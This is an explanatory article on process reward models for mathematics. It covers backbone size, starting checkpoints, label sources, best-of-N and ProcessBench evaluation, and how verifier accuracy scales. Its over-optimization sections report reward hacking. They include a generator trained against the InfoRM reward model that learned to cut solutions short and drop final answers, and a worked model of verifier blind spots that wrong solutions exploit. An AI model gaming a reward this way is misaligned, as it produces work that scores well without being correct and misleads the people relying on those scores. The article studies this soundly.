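# Backbone size and starting checkpoint for process reward models

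## What is a process reward model built from, and how is it tested?

A process reward model (PRM) reads a step-by-step solution, usually to a mathematics problem, and scores each step for correctness. Researchers make one by further training an existing language model, called the backbone, on solutions with labeled steps. An outcome reward model (ORM) is made in much the same way but gives one score to the whole solution. Both are verifiers, a term for any model used to judge solutions, including an ordinary chatbot prompted to look for mistakes. The model that writes the solutions is called the generator.

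People mainly use verifiers to pick the highest-scoring solution from many that the generator samples, or to provide rewards when training the generator by reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues compared PRMs with ORMs on grade-school problems in 2022 and found little difference in final accuracy. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the backbone, harder problems and far more human labels, and the PRM clearly outperformed the ORM.

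Anyone who builds a PRM has to choose the backbone's size, which saved version of its weights to start from (the starting checkpoint), and how closely it should be related to the generator. The PRM can start from the generator's own weights, from another model in the same family, or from an unrelated model.

### From language model to step classifier

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, its internal state, and an output layer turns that state into a probability for every possible next token. To build a PRM, an engineer replaces the output layer with a much smaller one, the scoring head, which turns the state into a single number between 0 and 1. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used two linear layers for the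 scoring head. Only the score at the last token of each step is used. The state at that token depends only on the problem and the solution up to that point, so one pass over the solution yields a score for every step.

The new head is optional, because a model can also classify steps through its ordinary output layer. Lightman and colleagues kept that layer and trained the model to predict a verdict token after each step. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reserved two special tokens, one for steps with potential and one for steps without.

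Write $r_t$ for the score of step $t$, $y_t$ for its label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $T$ for the number of steps. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, here in the form that Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) give in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

A correct step contributes $-\log r_t$, which is near zero when the score is near 1 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0. A wrong step contributes $-\log(1 - r_t)$, which is near zero when the score is near 0 and grows without limit as the score approaches 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of these terms small over many thousands of solutions. In the example in Hugging Face's *PRM Trainer* documentation, training a backbone of half a billion parameters to be a PRM takes about an hour on eight GPUs.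 Lightman and colleagues describe the move from predicting words to classifying steps as a large shift for the model, and they needed low learning rates to keep training stable.

One of the published solutions is for a problem in which 30 students take a test; 20 score 80, 8 score 90 and 2 score 100. GPT-4 found the correct average 93.5% of the time, but it made a mistake in the middle of one attempt, and the PRM caught it. Here is that attempt, shortened, with PRM scores invented for illustration.

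| Step | Correct? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. | Yes | 0.98 |
| 2. That equals 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100. | No | 0.07 |
| 3. That is 1,680 + 720 + 100 = 2,500. | Follows from step 2 | 0.20 |
| 4. 2,500 ÷ 30 is about 83.33. | Wrong answer | 0.15 |

Step 2 effectively counts one of the two scores of 100 as an 80. The true total is 2,520 and the average is 84. If this solution were in the training set, step 1 would add $-\log 0.98 \approx 0.02$ to the loss and step 2 would add $-\log(1-0.07) \approx 0.07$. If the model had given step 2 a score of 0.9 instead of 0.07, that step would have added 2.3.

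It is unclear how to label step 3, because its arithmetic is correct if step 2 is accepted. Lightman and colleagues avoid the question by supervising only up to the first wrong step, and Zhang and colleagues delete every later step from their training data.

To compare whole solutions, we need to combine each solution's step scores into one number, such as their minimum or their product. The minimum of the four scores above is 0.07 and their product is about 0.002. A correct solution with scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.95 would get 0.95 by minimum and 0.87 by product, so both rules prefer it. The product can be read as the probability that every step is right, but it penalizes longer solutions. Four steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.81 and ten have a product of 0.60, while the minimum is 0.95 in both cases. Lightman and colleagues tried both rules when choosing among 1,860 solutions per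 problem, and solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

The PRMs described so far are discriminative, meaning they output scores in one pass without generating text. A generative PRM first writes out a check of the step, then gives a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to turn the verdict into a number, which is to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at that point. Writing the check uses many more tokens per solution, but it lets a small backbone use extra computation.

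### Starting checkpoints

A base checkpoint comes straight from pretraining, in which the model learns only to predict the next token in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned checkpoint has had further training on example answers, and usually on preferences between answers, to follow users' requests. A math-specialized checkpoint has had additional training on a large amount of mathematical text. A reasoning-trained checkpoint has learned to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, typically through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

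Extra mathematical training greatly improves problem solving. Many open PRMs start from the Qwen2.5-Math family. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) puts the family's 72-billion-parameter base model at 66.8% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, which is 15.7 points above the general-purpose Qwen2-72B. These scores don't show whether a better solver makes a better step classifier.

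The four labels overlap. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the most common starting point in this literature, is both math-specialized and instruction-tuned. The "base" GPT-4 of Lightman and colleagues had no training on human preferences, but they trained it on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material before making it a verifier. So two PRMs with different starting checkpoints often differ in several ways at once. The cleanest comparison would use checkpoints with a common ancestor, which the open Olmo 3 family offers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 checkpoints of 7 billion parameters, including a base model, an instruction-tuned line and a "Think" line that both descend from it, and six models that went from the base directly to reinforcement learning.

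### Where the labels come from

The other ingredient is labelled steps, and there are three sources of them.

People can write the labels. OpenAI's PRM800K, the best-known human-labeled set, has about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. Human labels are accurate but expensive.

Monte Carlo labeling requires a known final answer but no human judgment of the steps. Wang and colleagues had a second model continue the solution eight times from the end of each step and checked how often it reached the right answer. A "hard" label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that do, so three successes in eight give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375.

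This measures how likely the solution is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is right. Xie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A wrong step can look right if a capable model notices and corrects it, and a right step can look wrong if a weak model gets the rest of the solution wrong. The worked example in Hugging Face's documentation, which uses the Math-Shepherd data, seems to show the first kind. A class has 45 students, a third of them under 11, and the solution begins by computing 11 − 1/3 = 7. This calculation makes no sense, but the step is labelled "True", and the page counts it as a success when the newly trained PRM also predicts "True".

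A third option is to have a large language model write the labels. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for this, and for their released PRMs they kept only the solutions where the model-written and Monte Carlo labels agreed on the location of the error. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained this way has in part learned to imitate a model about ten times its size, which may help explain why a small verifier does surprisingly well.

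Training labels can matter more than the choice of backbone. On ProcessBench, an error-finding test described below, three PRMs that all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 28.9 when trained on the Math-Shepherd labels, 56.5 on PRM800K, and 73.5 on the filtered set. Comparing backbone sizes is therefore of little use unless the models were trained on the same labels.

### Best-of-N accuracy

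In a best-of-N test, the experimenter samples N solutions to each problem, keeps the one the PRM scores highest, and counts how often its final answer is right. The baseline is majority voting (also called self-consistency), which takes the most common final answer among the N and needs no verifier. The upper limit is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct, since the PRM can only choose among those solutions. If the generator solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls coverage. With $p = 0.2$ and eight attempts, coverage is 83%.

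Majority voting is a baseline that many PRMs fail to beat. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks. Majority voting scored 66.2%, and a perfect selector would have scored 74.7%. Nine of the eleven PRMs they compared scored below 66.2%. Xie and colleagues used a different generator and four benchmarks, on which majority voting scored 75.8% and a perfect selector would have scored 81.8%. Two PRMs there did worse than the 72.7% the generator reached with a single attempt. A strong verifier with more samples can do far better. On recent science and mathematics exams, the GPT-4 PRM of Lightman and colleagues scored 72.9% when choosing among 100 solutions, against 61.3% for majority voting.

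With eight samples, the range between baseline and ceiling was 8.5 points in one study and 6 in the other, and PRMs often differ by a point or less. The rule for combining step scores can change the result by more than a point. One PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 64.1% using the minimum step score, 65.9% using the product, and 66.7% using only the last step's score. They argue that a Monte Carlo score already estimates the chance of eventual success, so the last score covers the whole solution and multiplying the scores makes no sense. For the PRM trained on human labels, the last-step rule was the worst of the three.

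### ProcessBench F1

The second kind of test checks the steps directly. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions from twelve generators to problems from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH, and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared it free of errors, and a solution stayed in the set only if three of them agreed. The verifier has the same task, and a PRM's prediction is the first step whose score falls below a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which still uses this test, sets the threshold at 0.5. In the class-average example, the first two steps score 0.98 and 0.07, so the PRM correctly predicts step 2. If step 1 had scored 0.45, the PRM would have predicted step 1 and received no credit for detecting that the solution had an error.

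This gives two accuracies, $a$ on flawed solutions and $b$ on correct ones. ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A PRM that scores 40% on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones has an F1 of 2 × 40 × 90 / 130, or about 55%, compared with an ordinary average of 65%. F1 is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number, so a PRM cannot score well by approving everything. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd labels came close to doing that on Omni-MATH, where it passed 95.0% of the correct solutions, found the error in 4.0% of the flawed ones, and got an F1 of 7.7. A PRM's main score is its average F1 over the four problem sets.

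### Why the two tests disagree

If a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, a verifier gets credit for choosing it under best-of-N accuracy but loses credit on ProcessBench for judging it error-free. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Among the solutions with correct final answers that Zheng and colleagues had annotated for ProcessBench, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

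Zhang and colleagues show how this affects the rankings. They trained PRMs on four sets of labels and tested each PRM in three ways. The last column shows accuracy on only the ProcessBench solutions that have a correct final answer but contain a wrong step.

| Labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 | Right answer, wrong step (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 3.8 |
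| Monte Carlo (their own) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 22.2 |
| Model-written | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 26.2 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 38.2 |

In the lower three rows, the better a PRM is at finding errors, the worse it does at best-of-8. The best-of-8 differences are so small that the reversal may be partly noise. The safer reading is that best-of-8 scores barely reflect a difference in error-finding that is plain on ProcessBench. An ORM shows the mismatch between the two tests more clearly. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scored 68.9% at best-of-8, well above majority voting, but only 38.9 on ProcessBench when the same researchers made it score each solution step by step. A larger backbone can therefore help on one test and make almost no difference on the other.

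### True positive and true negative rates

In some studies, the verifier accepts or rejects each whole solution. A PRM can do this too, by applying a cut-off to its solution score. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates such verifiers with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference, even if one of its steps is wrong. The two rates resemble the two accuracies that ProcessBench F1 combines, but TNR is more lenient than ProcessBench's accuracy on flawed solutions because the verifier does not have to locate the error.

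How much each rate matters depends on the generator. Suppose 20% of a generator's solutions are correct and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7. Out of 100 solutions, it accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones and 24 of the 80 wrong ones, so 43% of the solutions it accepts are correct. Raising TNR to 0.9 increases that share to 69%, while raising TPR to 1.0 instead increases it only to 45%.

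## How does accuracy change as the backbone grows?

In nearly every published comparison, a larger backbone makes a better verifier. The gains are large up to a few billion parameters and much smaller beyond that. Isolating the effect of size requires training several models from one family on the same labels and having them score the same solutions. Most of the experiments below nearly meet these conditions.

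### Seven sizes of Qwen2.5

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of backbone sizes. They trained PRMs from all seven sizes of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model: 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The mathematical training data came from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. All seven PRMs judged solutions from the same generator, on problems from PRM800K and from MATH-500, a held-out test set of 500 MATH problems.

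Chen and colleagues plot accuracy against size. The curve climbs quickly among the small models and then flattens, which they call diminishing returns.

The gain in accuracy from a larger backbone can be measured per parameter or per doubling of size. The step from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters adds one billion, and the step from 32 to 72 billion adds forty billion, so if both steps raised accuracy equally, the second would gain a fortieth as much per parameter. This matters to anyone paying for the hardware, because the computation needed to score a solution grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the largest model in the sweep needs about 144 times as much computation as the smallest. The gain per doubling is a better measure of whether progress is running out. There are about seven doublings between 0.5 and 72 billion, and accuracy could rise steadily with each one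 even as the gain per parameter shrinks.

The same researchers also found that accuracy stayed flat early in PRM training, then jumped, then rose slowly. If the jump comes at a different point for each backbone size, a sweep that stops every model after the same number of steps favors some sizes over others.

### Seven billion against 72 billion

The clearest results for the largest backbones come from two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released, which start from the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. Both were evaluated on the best-of-8 test described earlier, in which majority voting scored 66.2% and a verifier could add at most 8.5 points.

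| | 7B PRM | 72B PRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProcessBench F1 | 73.5 | 78.3 |
| Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Points above majority voting | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Share of the available 8.5 points | 16% | 36% |

The 72B PRM's F1 is only 7% higher than the 7B PRM's in relative terms, but its margin over majority voting is more than twice as large. Out of 1,000 problems, the 7B PRM solves 14 more than majority voting and the 72B PRM solves 31 more. The relative increase is large partly because majority voting already solves most of the solvable problems, which keeps both margins small. In absolute terms, best-of-8 accuracy rose less than F1 did (1.7 points against 4.8).

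The two tests also reward different abilities. Suppose the lowest step score in a wrong solution is 0.92 from the 7B model and 0.88 from the 72B model, while the lowest in a correct solution is 0.90 from both. The 7B model picks the wrong solution and the 72B model picks the correct one. With a threshold of 0.5, though, both models miss the error, so neither gets credit for it on ProcessBench. A larger backbone can therefore rank solutions better without finding more errors.

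A PRM that gets better at catching wrong steps in solutions that reach correct answers gains F1 but may lose best-of-8 accuracy.

The same gain in F1 does not always bring the same gain in best-of-8 accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tested two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one scores 5.7 points higher on F1 (42.1 against 36.4), a wider gap than between the two Qwen models, but only 0.6 points higher at best-of-8 (64.8% against 64.2%), and neither beats majority voting.

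Comparing the 7B and 72B Qwen PRMs does not isolate the effect of size, because the 72-billion-parameter model that helped label the training data is much larger than the first PRM but the same size as the second. If label errors limit how accurate a PRM can get, they probably limit the 72B PRM more, and better labels might widen the gap.

### Qwen3 backbones from 1.7 to 8 billion

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares backbone sizes with more held constant. Its PRMs were trained on Qwen3 backbones from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with the same data and settings at every size. For each step, the PRM estimates the probability that the step breaks a solution that was valid so far and the probability that it repairs one that was not. Results improved with size on all four tests: best-of-N, ProcessBench, reinforcement learning and beam search.

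In beam search, the PRM guides the solution while the generator is still writing it. The generator, here always Qwen3-1.7B, starts each step with four partial solutions and proposes several continuations of each. The PRM scores these candidates, and the four with the highest scores carry over to the next step. With 12 continuations per partial solution, the PRM scores 48 candidates at each step.

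The researchers tested 1.7B and 4B backbones with several training methods. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for four of the methods. "Steps only" is a conventional PRM, and "steps and outcomes" also learns to predict whether the final answer is right. The "own guesses" PRM treats its own confident predictions as additional step labels.

| Training method | Backbone | 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 12 continuations |
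| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break and repair | 1.7B | 68.8 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Break and repair | 4B | 76.0 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Steps only | 1.7B | 54.8 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Steps only | 4B | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| Steps and outcomes | 1.7B | 67.4 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| Steps and outcomes | 4B | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| Own guesses | 1.7B | 65.3 | 64.8 | 67.7 |
| Own guesses | 4B | 68.2 | 64.4 | 65.7 |

For the first three methods, moving from a 1.7B to a 4B backbone adds 6 to 12 points. These gains are much larger than best-of-8 usually shows, presumably because the PRM is used to choose at every step instead of once at the end. For the fourth method, the larger backbone gains 2.9 points in one column and scores lower in the other two. The larger backbone does not make up for this method's bad labels, and may just learn them more thoroughly.

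A larger backbone also doesn't guarantee that a PRM is worth using. In the paper's best-of-N tests, Qwen3-1.7B solves 65.8% of MATH-500 problems in a single attempt, but it scores lower when either of the "steps only" PRMs selects from its answers.

### Outcome scores at 1.5, 7 and 72 billion

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) trains ORMs on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. Its method, CausalRM, tries to separate the features of a solution that should affect its score from those that should not, such as its length. These models score whole solutions, so the results are only indirect evidence about PRMs, but they include exact figures over a wide range of sizes.

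The test measures pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model gives a correct solution a higher score than an incorrect solution to the same problem. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 70.0 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| MATH | 51.8 | 58.4 | 63.5 |
| Algebra222 | 80.1 | 89.9 | 91.6 |
| GSM-Hard | 59.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| ASDiv | 88.2 | 89.9 | 92.6 |
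| MAWPS | 86.2 | 92.2 | 94.3 |
| SVAMP | 85.4 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| Average | 74.5 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| Training time (hours) | 0.8 | 6.5 | 26.5 |

The average rises by 6.7 points from 1.5B to 7B but by only 2.0 points from 7B to 72B, although the second increase in size is much larger. The gain per doubling in size falls from about 3.0 points to 0.6, so in this experiment returns diminish even per doubling.

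Accuracy flattens partly because some of the benchmarks are easy. MAWPS, ASDiv and SVAMP are collections of simple word problems, and the 7B model already gets about 90% of those pairs right. On MATH, the hardest of the seven benchmarks for these models, the 1.5B ORM is barely better than chance, and the 72B ORM still beats the 7B one by 5.1 points. Someone who tested only on the easy problems could conclude that 7B is enough.

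The 72B model scores 1.1 points lower than the 7B model on GSM8K and 0.2 points lower on SVAMP. Yang and colleagues trained the 7B model three times, and its scores on these benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The SVAMP drop is within that variation, so it isn't evidence that the larger model is worse. The GSM8K drop is larger, but with only one score for the 72B model, it is hard to say whether it would recur.

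### How more candidates can make accuracy fall

So far the number of candidate solutions, N, has been small. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one solution is correct, but also that the verifier gives a wrong solution a high score. Because best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, adding candidates may not improve accuracy. Researchers use the term over-optimization, or reward hacking, for cases where selecting or training harder against a verifier's score stops improving true accuracy or lowers it.

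A made-up case shows how it works. A generator solves a problem 30% of the time. The verifier ranks solutions perfectly except for a blind spot: it gives 2% of the wrong solutions a higher score than any correct one. If the sample contains no such solution and at least one correct one, best-of-N succeeds. If it contains even one blind-spot solution, best-of-N picks that solution and fails. The probability of success with N samples is then

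$$(1 - 0.7 \times 0.02)^N - (0.7 \times 0.98)^N$$

The first term is the chance that no sample falls in the blind spot. The second term subtracts the chance that every sample is wrong but none falls in the blind spot. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a better verifier, whose blind spot covers 0.2% of wrong solutions.

| N | At least one correct solution | Success, 2% blind spot | Success, 0.2% blind spot |
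| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 72% | 76% |
| 8 | 94% | 84% | 93% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 80% | 97% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 41% | 91% |

The two verifiers barely differ in accuracy with four samples, but with 64, one is more than twice as accurate as the other. A test at N = 4 or N = 8 can therefore miss most of the advantage of a better verifier.

Real verifiers don't have such a sharp boundary between good judgment and blind spot. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the general case, in which correct and wrong solutions each have their own distribution of scores. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct solution beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both distributions are bell curves, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$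 (c for correct, w for wrong). The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies near

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

When n is small, the mean matters most, and a verifier that scores correct solutions higher on average does well. As n grows, the second term grows too, and the wider distribution eventually produces the highest score. If the wrong solutions have the lower mean but the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. Setting the two maxima equal gives the number of samples at which the wrong solutions catch up:

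$$n^\star = e^{d^2/2}$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two means divided by the gap between the two standard deviations. The formula gives an approximate crossover, not the exact N at which accuracy peaks, but it suggests why a modest improvement in the verifier could matter a lot. If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.4, the crossover comes at about 23 samples. If a larger backbone widens the gap between the means to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the crossover moves to about 1,130. A user who draws up to 64 samples would see only the first verifier go wrong.

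Yano and colleagues show that going from one sample to two improves accuracy exactly when a correct solution outscores a wrong one more than half the time. The pairwise accuracy in the CausalRM table is this frequency, and it reveals little about the extreme scores that decide the outcome when N is large.

### Do larger verifiers withstand more selection?

*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how PRM accuracy changes with backbone size. This group, which is not the one behind the Qwen PRMs, trained PRMs from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data. They then used each PRM to choose among solutions from one 7-billion-parameter generator, which solves 29.4% of MATH-500 problems in a single attempt. The training labels are a variant of Monte Carlo labels that gives more weight to successful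 continuations. With the setting used for these models, three successes in eight continuations would give a label of about 0.61, between the soft label of 0.375 and the hard label of 1.

| N | 1B | 3B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 32.3 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| 8 | 34.2 | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| 16 | 37.0 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| 32 | 36.4 | 40.8 | 40.5 |
| 64 | 36.3 | 41.9 | 41.3 |

The 1B model's accuracy peaks at 16 samples and then falls by 0.7 percentage points, while the other two models keep improving. That fall is three or four problems out of 500, and these scores have standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.9 points across five random seeds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues overstate it when they describe severe reward hacking and say accuracy falls by about 2%. The data do support the weaker claim that the 1B model stops benefiting from extra samples. Over the same range, from 16 to 64 samples, the 3B model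 gains 3.0 points, well beyond the variation between seeds. The researchers also trained 1B and 3B PRMs with ordinary hard and soft labels, and again the 1B versions were flat from 16 samples on while the 3B versions kept improving.

The 3B and 8B models are about equally good on MATH-500. On the easier GSM8K problems, however, accuracy with 64 samples is 84.0% for 1B, 85.4% for 3B and 89.5% for 8B, so most of the improvement comes between 3B and 8B. The reason is unclear, partly because the two smaller PRMs started from instruction-tuned checkpoints and the 8B one from a base checkpoint.

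Two other experiments support the same conclusion. The first is the beam search in the table above, where selection gets harder as the number of continuations grows. With "steps and outcomes" training, accuracy drops from 67.4% to 64.0% for the 1.7B backbone as continuations increase from 4 to 12, but stays level for the 4B backbone. With the break-and-repair method, the 1.7B backbone stops improving after 8 continuations, while the 4B backbone keeps improving.

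The other comes from *AgentV-RL* (2026), which prompted Qwen3 models of three sizes, without any verifier training, to verify solutions and write out their checks. It increased the number of candidates from 32 to 128. The second set of problems comes from China's university entrance exam.

| Problems | N | 0.6B verifier | 1.7B verifier | 4B verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 32 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 73.8 |
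| MATH-500 | 64 | 63.2 | 67.4 | 76.2 |
| MATH-500 | 128 | 62.2 | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 32 | 43.9 | 46.5 | 54.5 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 64 | 44.9 | 49.4 | 55.1 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 128 | 43.1 | 48.3 | 57.4 |

From 64 to 128 candidates, the smallest verifier gets worse on both sets, the middle one gets worse on one of them, and the largest gets better on both. Each decline is under two points and could be chance. But the Llama and beam-search results show the same ordering by size, and the three results come from different kinds of verifier, so the ordering is more believable than it would be from any one result alone.

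The point at which extra samples stop helping depends on the generator and the training data as well as on the backbone, so the results above don't establish a size above which a verifier is safe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also paired an 8B PRM, trained on a weaker model's solutions, with a much better generator that solves 66.2% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt. Accuracy was 70.4% with both 8 and 64 samples. An 8B PRM trained on soft labels peaked at 69.3% with 16 samples and fell to 68.3% with 64.

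### Size when the verifier provides rewards

A verifier's mistakes matter more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N, because training teaches the generator to produce whatever scores well, including solutions that exploit those mistakes. In best-of-N, the generator doesn't change, so such solutions appear only by chance.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data. Both their PRMs and their ORMs got better with size in best-of-N tests on mathematics. They then used the ORMs as rewards to train a 9-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 50.7% on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Using PPO, the standard training algorithm, with four sampled responses per prompt, the 9B reward model raised this average to 52.3% and the 32B one raised it to 53.5%. With 16 responses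 per prompt, the averages were 53.0% and 53.6%, halving the larger model's advantage. These gains are much smaller than the same reward models' gains in best-of-N selection.

The larger reward model did not help everywhere. On MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, the original model scored 71.4%. After PPO with 16 responses per prompt, it scored 71.1% with the smaller reward model and 69.4% with the larger one. The smaller reward model also did better on human preferences, where Hou and colleagues suggest that a larger model may overfit the noise in the training data.

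Verifiers with the same backbone size and similar pairwise accuracy can differ greatly in their resistance to over-optimization, so those two measures are not enough for choosing one for reinforcement learning. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues trained InfoRM, an earlier design that filters the backbone's internal state before scoring it, and compared it with a standard ORM on the same 7B backbone. Their pairwise accuracies on GSM8K and MATH were similar, averaging 66.1% for InfoRM and 67.9% for the standard ORM. But when each was used as the reward for training a generator that began at 66.9%, the generator rose to 67.8% with the standard ORM and fell to 48.0% with InfoRM. The generator trained against InfoRM had started to cut its solutions short and leave out the final answer.

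### Why there is no scaling formula yet

For the pretraining of language models, researchers have formulas that predict the error of a large model from the errors of smaller ones. A common form, with $S$ for the number of parameters, is

$$\text{error} = E + A\,S^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the error that remains however large the model gets, and $A$ and $\alpha$ determine how quickly the rest shrinks as the model grows. A formula like this for PRMs would let a developer train a few small models and work out whether a 72B version was worth the expense. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to generative reward models, but there is no agreed formula for PRMs that classify steps.

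Most existing sweeps cover too few backbone sizes to test the formula, which has three unknowns and so will fit results at three sizes almost automatically. The Llama and CausalRM comparisons each have three sizes, and the Qwen PRMs have two. Only the seven-size sweep by Chen and colleagues has more sizes than the formula has unknowns. But one set of labels would give only one estimate of $E$, which probably depends heavily on the labels, since a model that learned its labels perfectly would also learn their mistakes.

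There is also little information about how much accuracy varies by chance between training runs. Fine-tuning the same backbone twice gives two slightly different PRMs, and above 7B the differences between sizes are often only a point or two. Researchers would have to train each size several times to tell whether such differences are due to chance, which is expensive for the larger models, where repeated runs are most needed.

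Most of these results use Alibaba's Qwen models as backbones, including the seven-size sweep, the 7B and 72B PRMs, the Qwen3 sweep, the CausalRM table and the *AgentV-RL* results. The exceptions here are one set of Llama models and one pair of GLM models. Models in a family tend to share training data and methods, so the point where the Qwen curve flattens may depend as much on how Alibaba trains its small models as on how many parameters a verifier needs.

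## How small can a verifier be, and what makes up for its size?

On ProcessBench, a verifier with 7 billion parameters can outscore one with 72 billion, and one with 4 billion has scored slightly above GPT-4o. Small verifiers make up for their size with better training labels, more computation for each judgment, or information they would otherwise have to infer. Most of these substitutes rely on a larger model at some point, usually before or during training, so a verifier that needs little compute to run may still have taken a lot to produce.

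### Labels against parameters

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on a single 7B backbone, and their ProcessBench F1 ranged from 28.9 to 73.5 depending on the labels. Changing the labels thus made a difference of up to 44.6 points, while moving from 7B to 72B with the best labels added only 4.8. On the best-of-8 test, the same change of labels added 3.3 points and the larger backbone added 1.7, so the labels still mattered more, but only about twice as much.

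Bad labels can cancel out a size advantage. The 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM scores only 36.4 on ProcessBench, but it beats six of the 7B and 8B PRMs in the same comparison. All six were trained on Monte Carlo labels or on final answers alone.

Labels alone don't account for the whole 44.6-point difference, because the training sets also contain different solutions. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same 860,000 solutions and replaced Monte Carlo labels with model-written ones, F1 rose by 6.4 points, which is still more than it rose with a tenfold increase in backbone size.

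### Distilling a large judge into a small classifier

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Here the larger model is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that labeled steps for the Qwen team. The small model is trained only on which steps passed, not on the judge's explanations.

Zhang and colleagues had Qwen's math models write six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems with known answers. They then applied the filter mentioned earlier, keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was.

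A made-up example shows why agreement helps. Suppose the judge labels 80% of solutions correctly, the Monte Carlo method labels 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 56% of solutions and both are wrong on 6%. The filter keeps a solution with two wrong labels only if both labels mark the same step. If that happens a quarter of the time, only 1.5% of all solutions are kept with a wrong label, and about 97% of the kept labels are correct. Real mistakes are not independent, since both methods can fail on the same hard problem, so the true figure is probably lower. The filter probably also favors easy problems, where the two methods agree more often.

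The measured benefit of filtering varies a lot. Filtering the set of 860,000 solutions kept about 40% of them, and the resulting PRM scored 46.3, level with the one trained on all of the judge's labels. Filtering a larger set from 3 million down to 1.5 million raised F1 from 40.2 to 66.5. The filter seems to help far more when plenty of data is left afterwards, although two experiments aren't enough to be sure.

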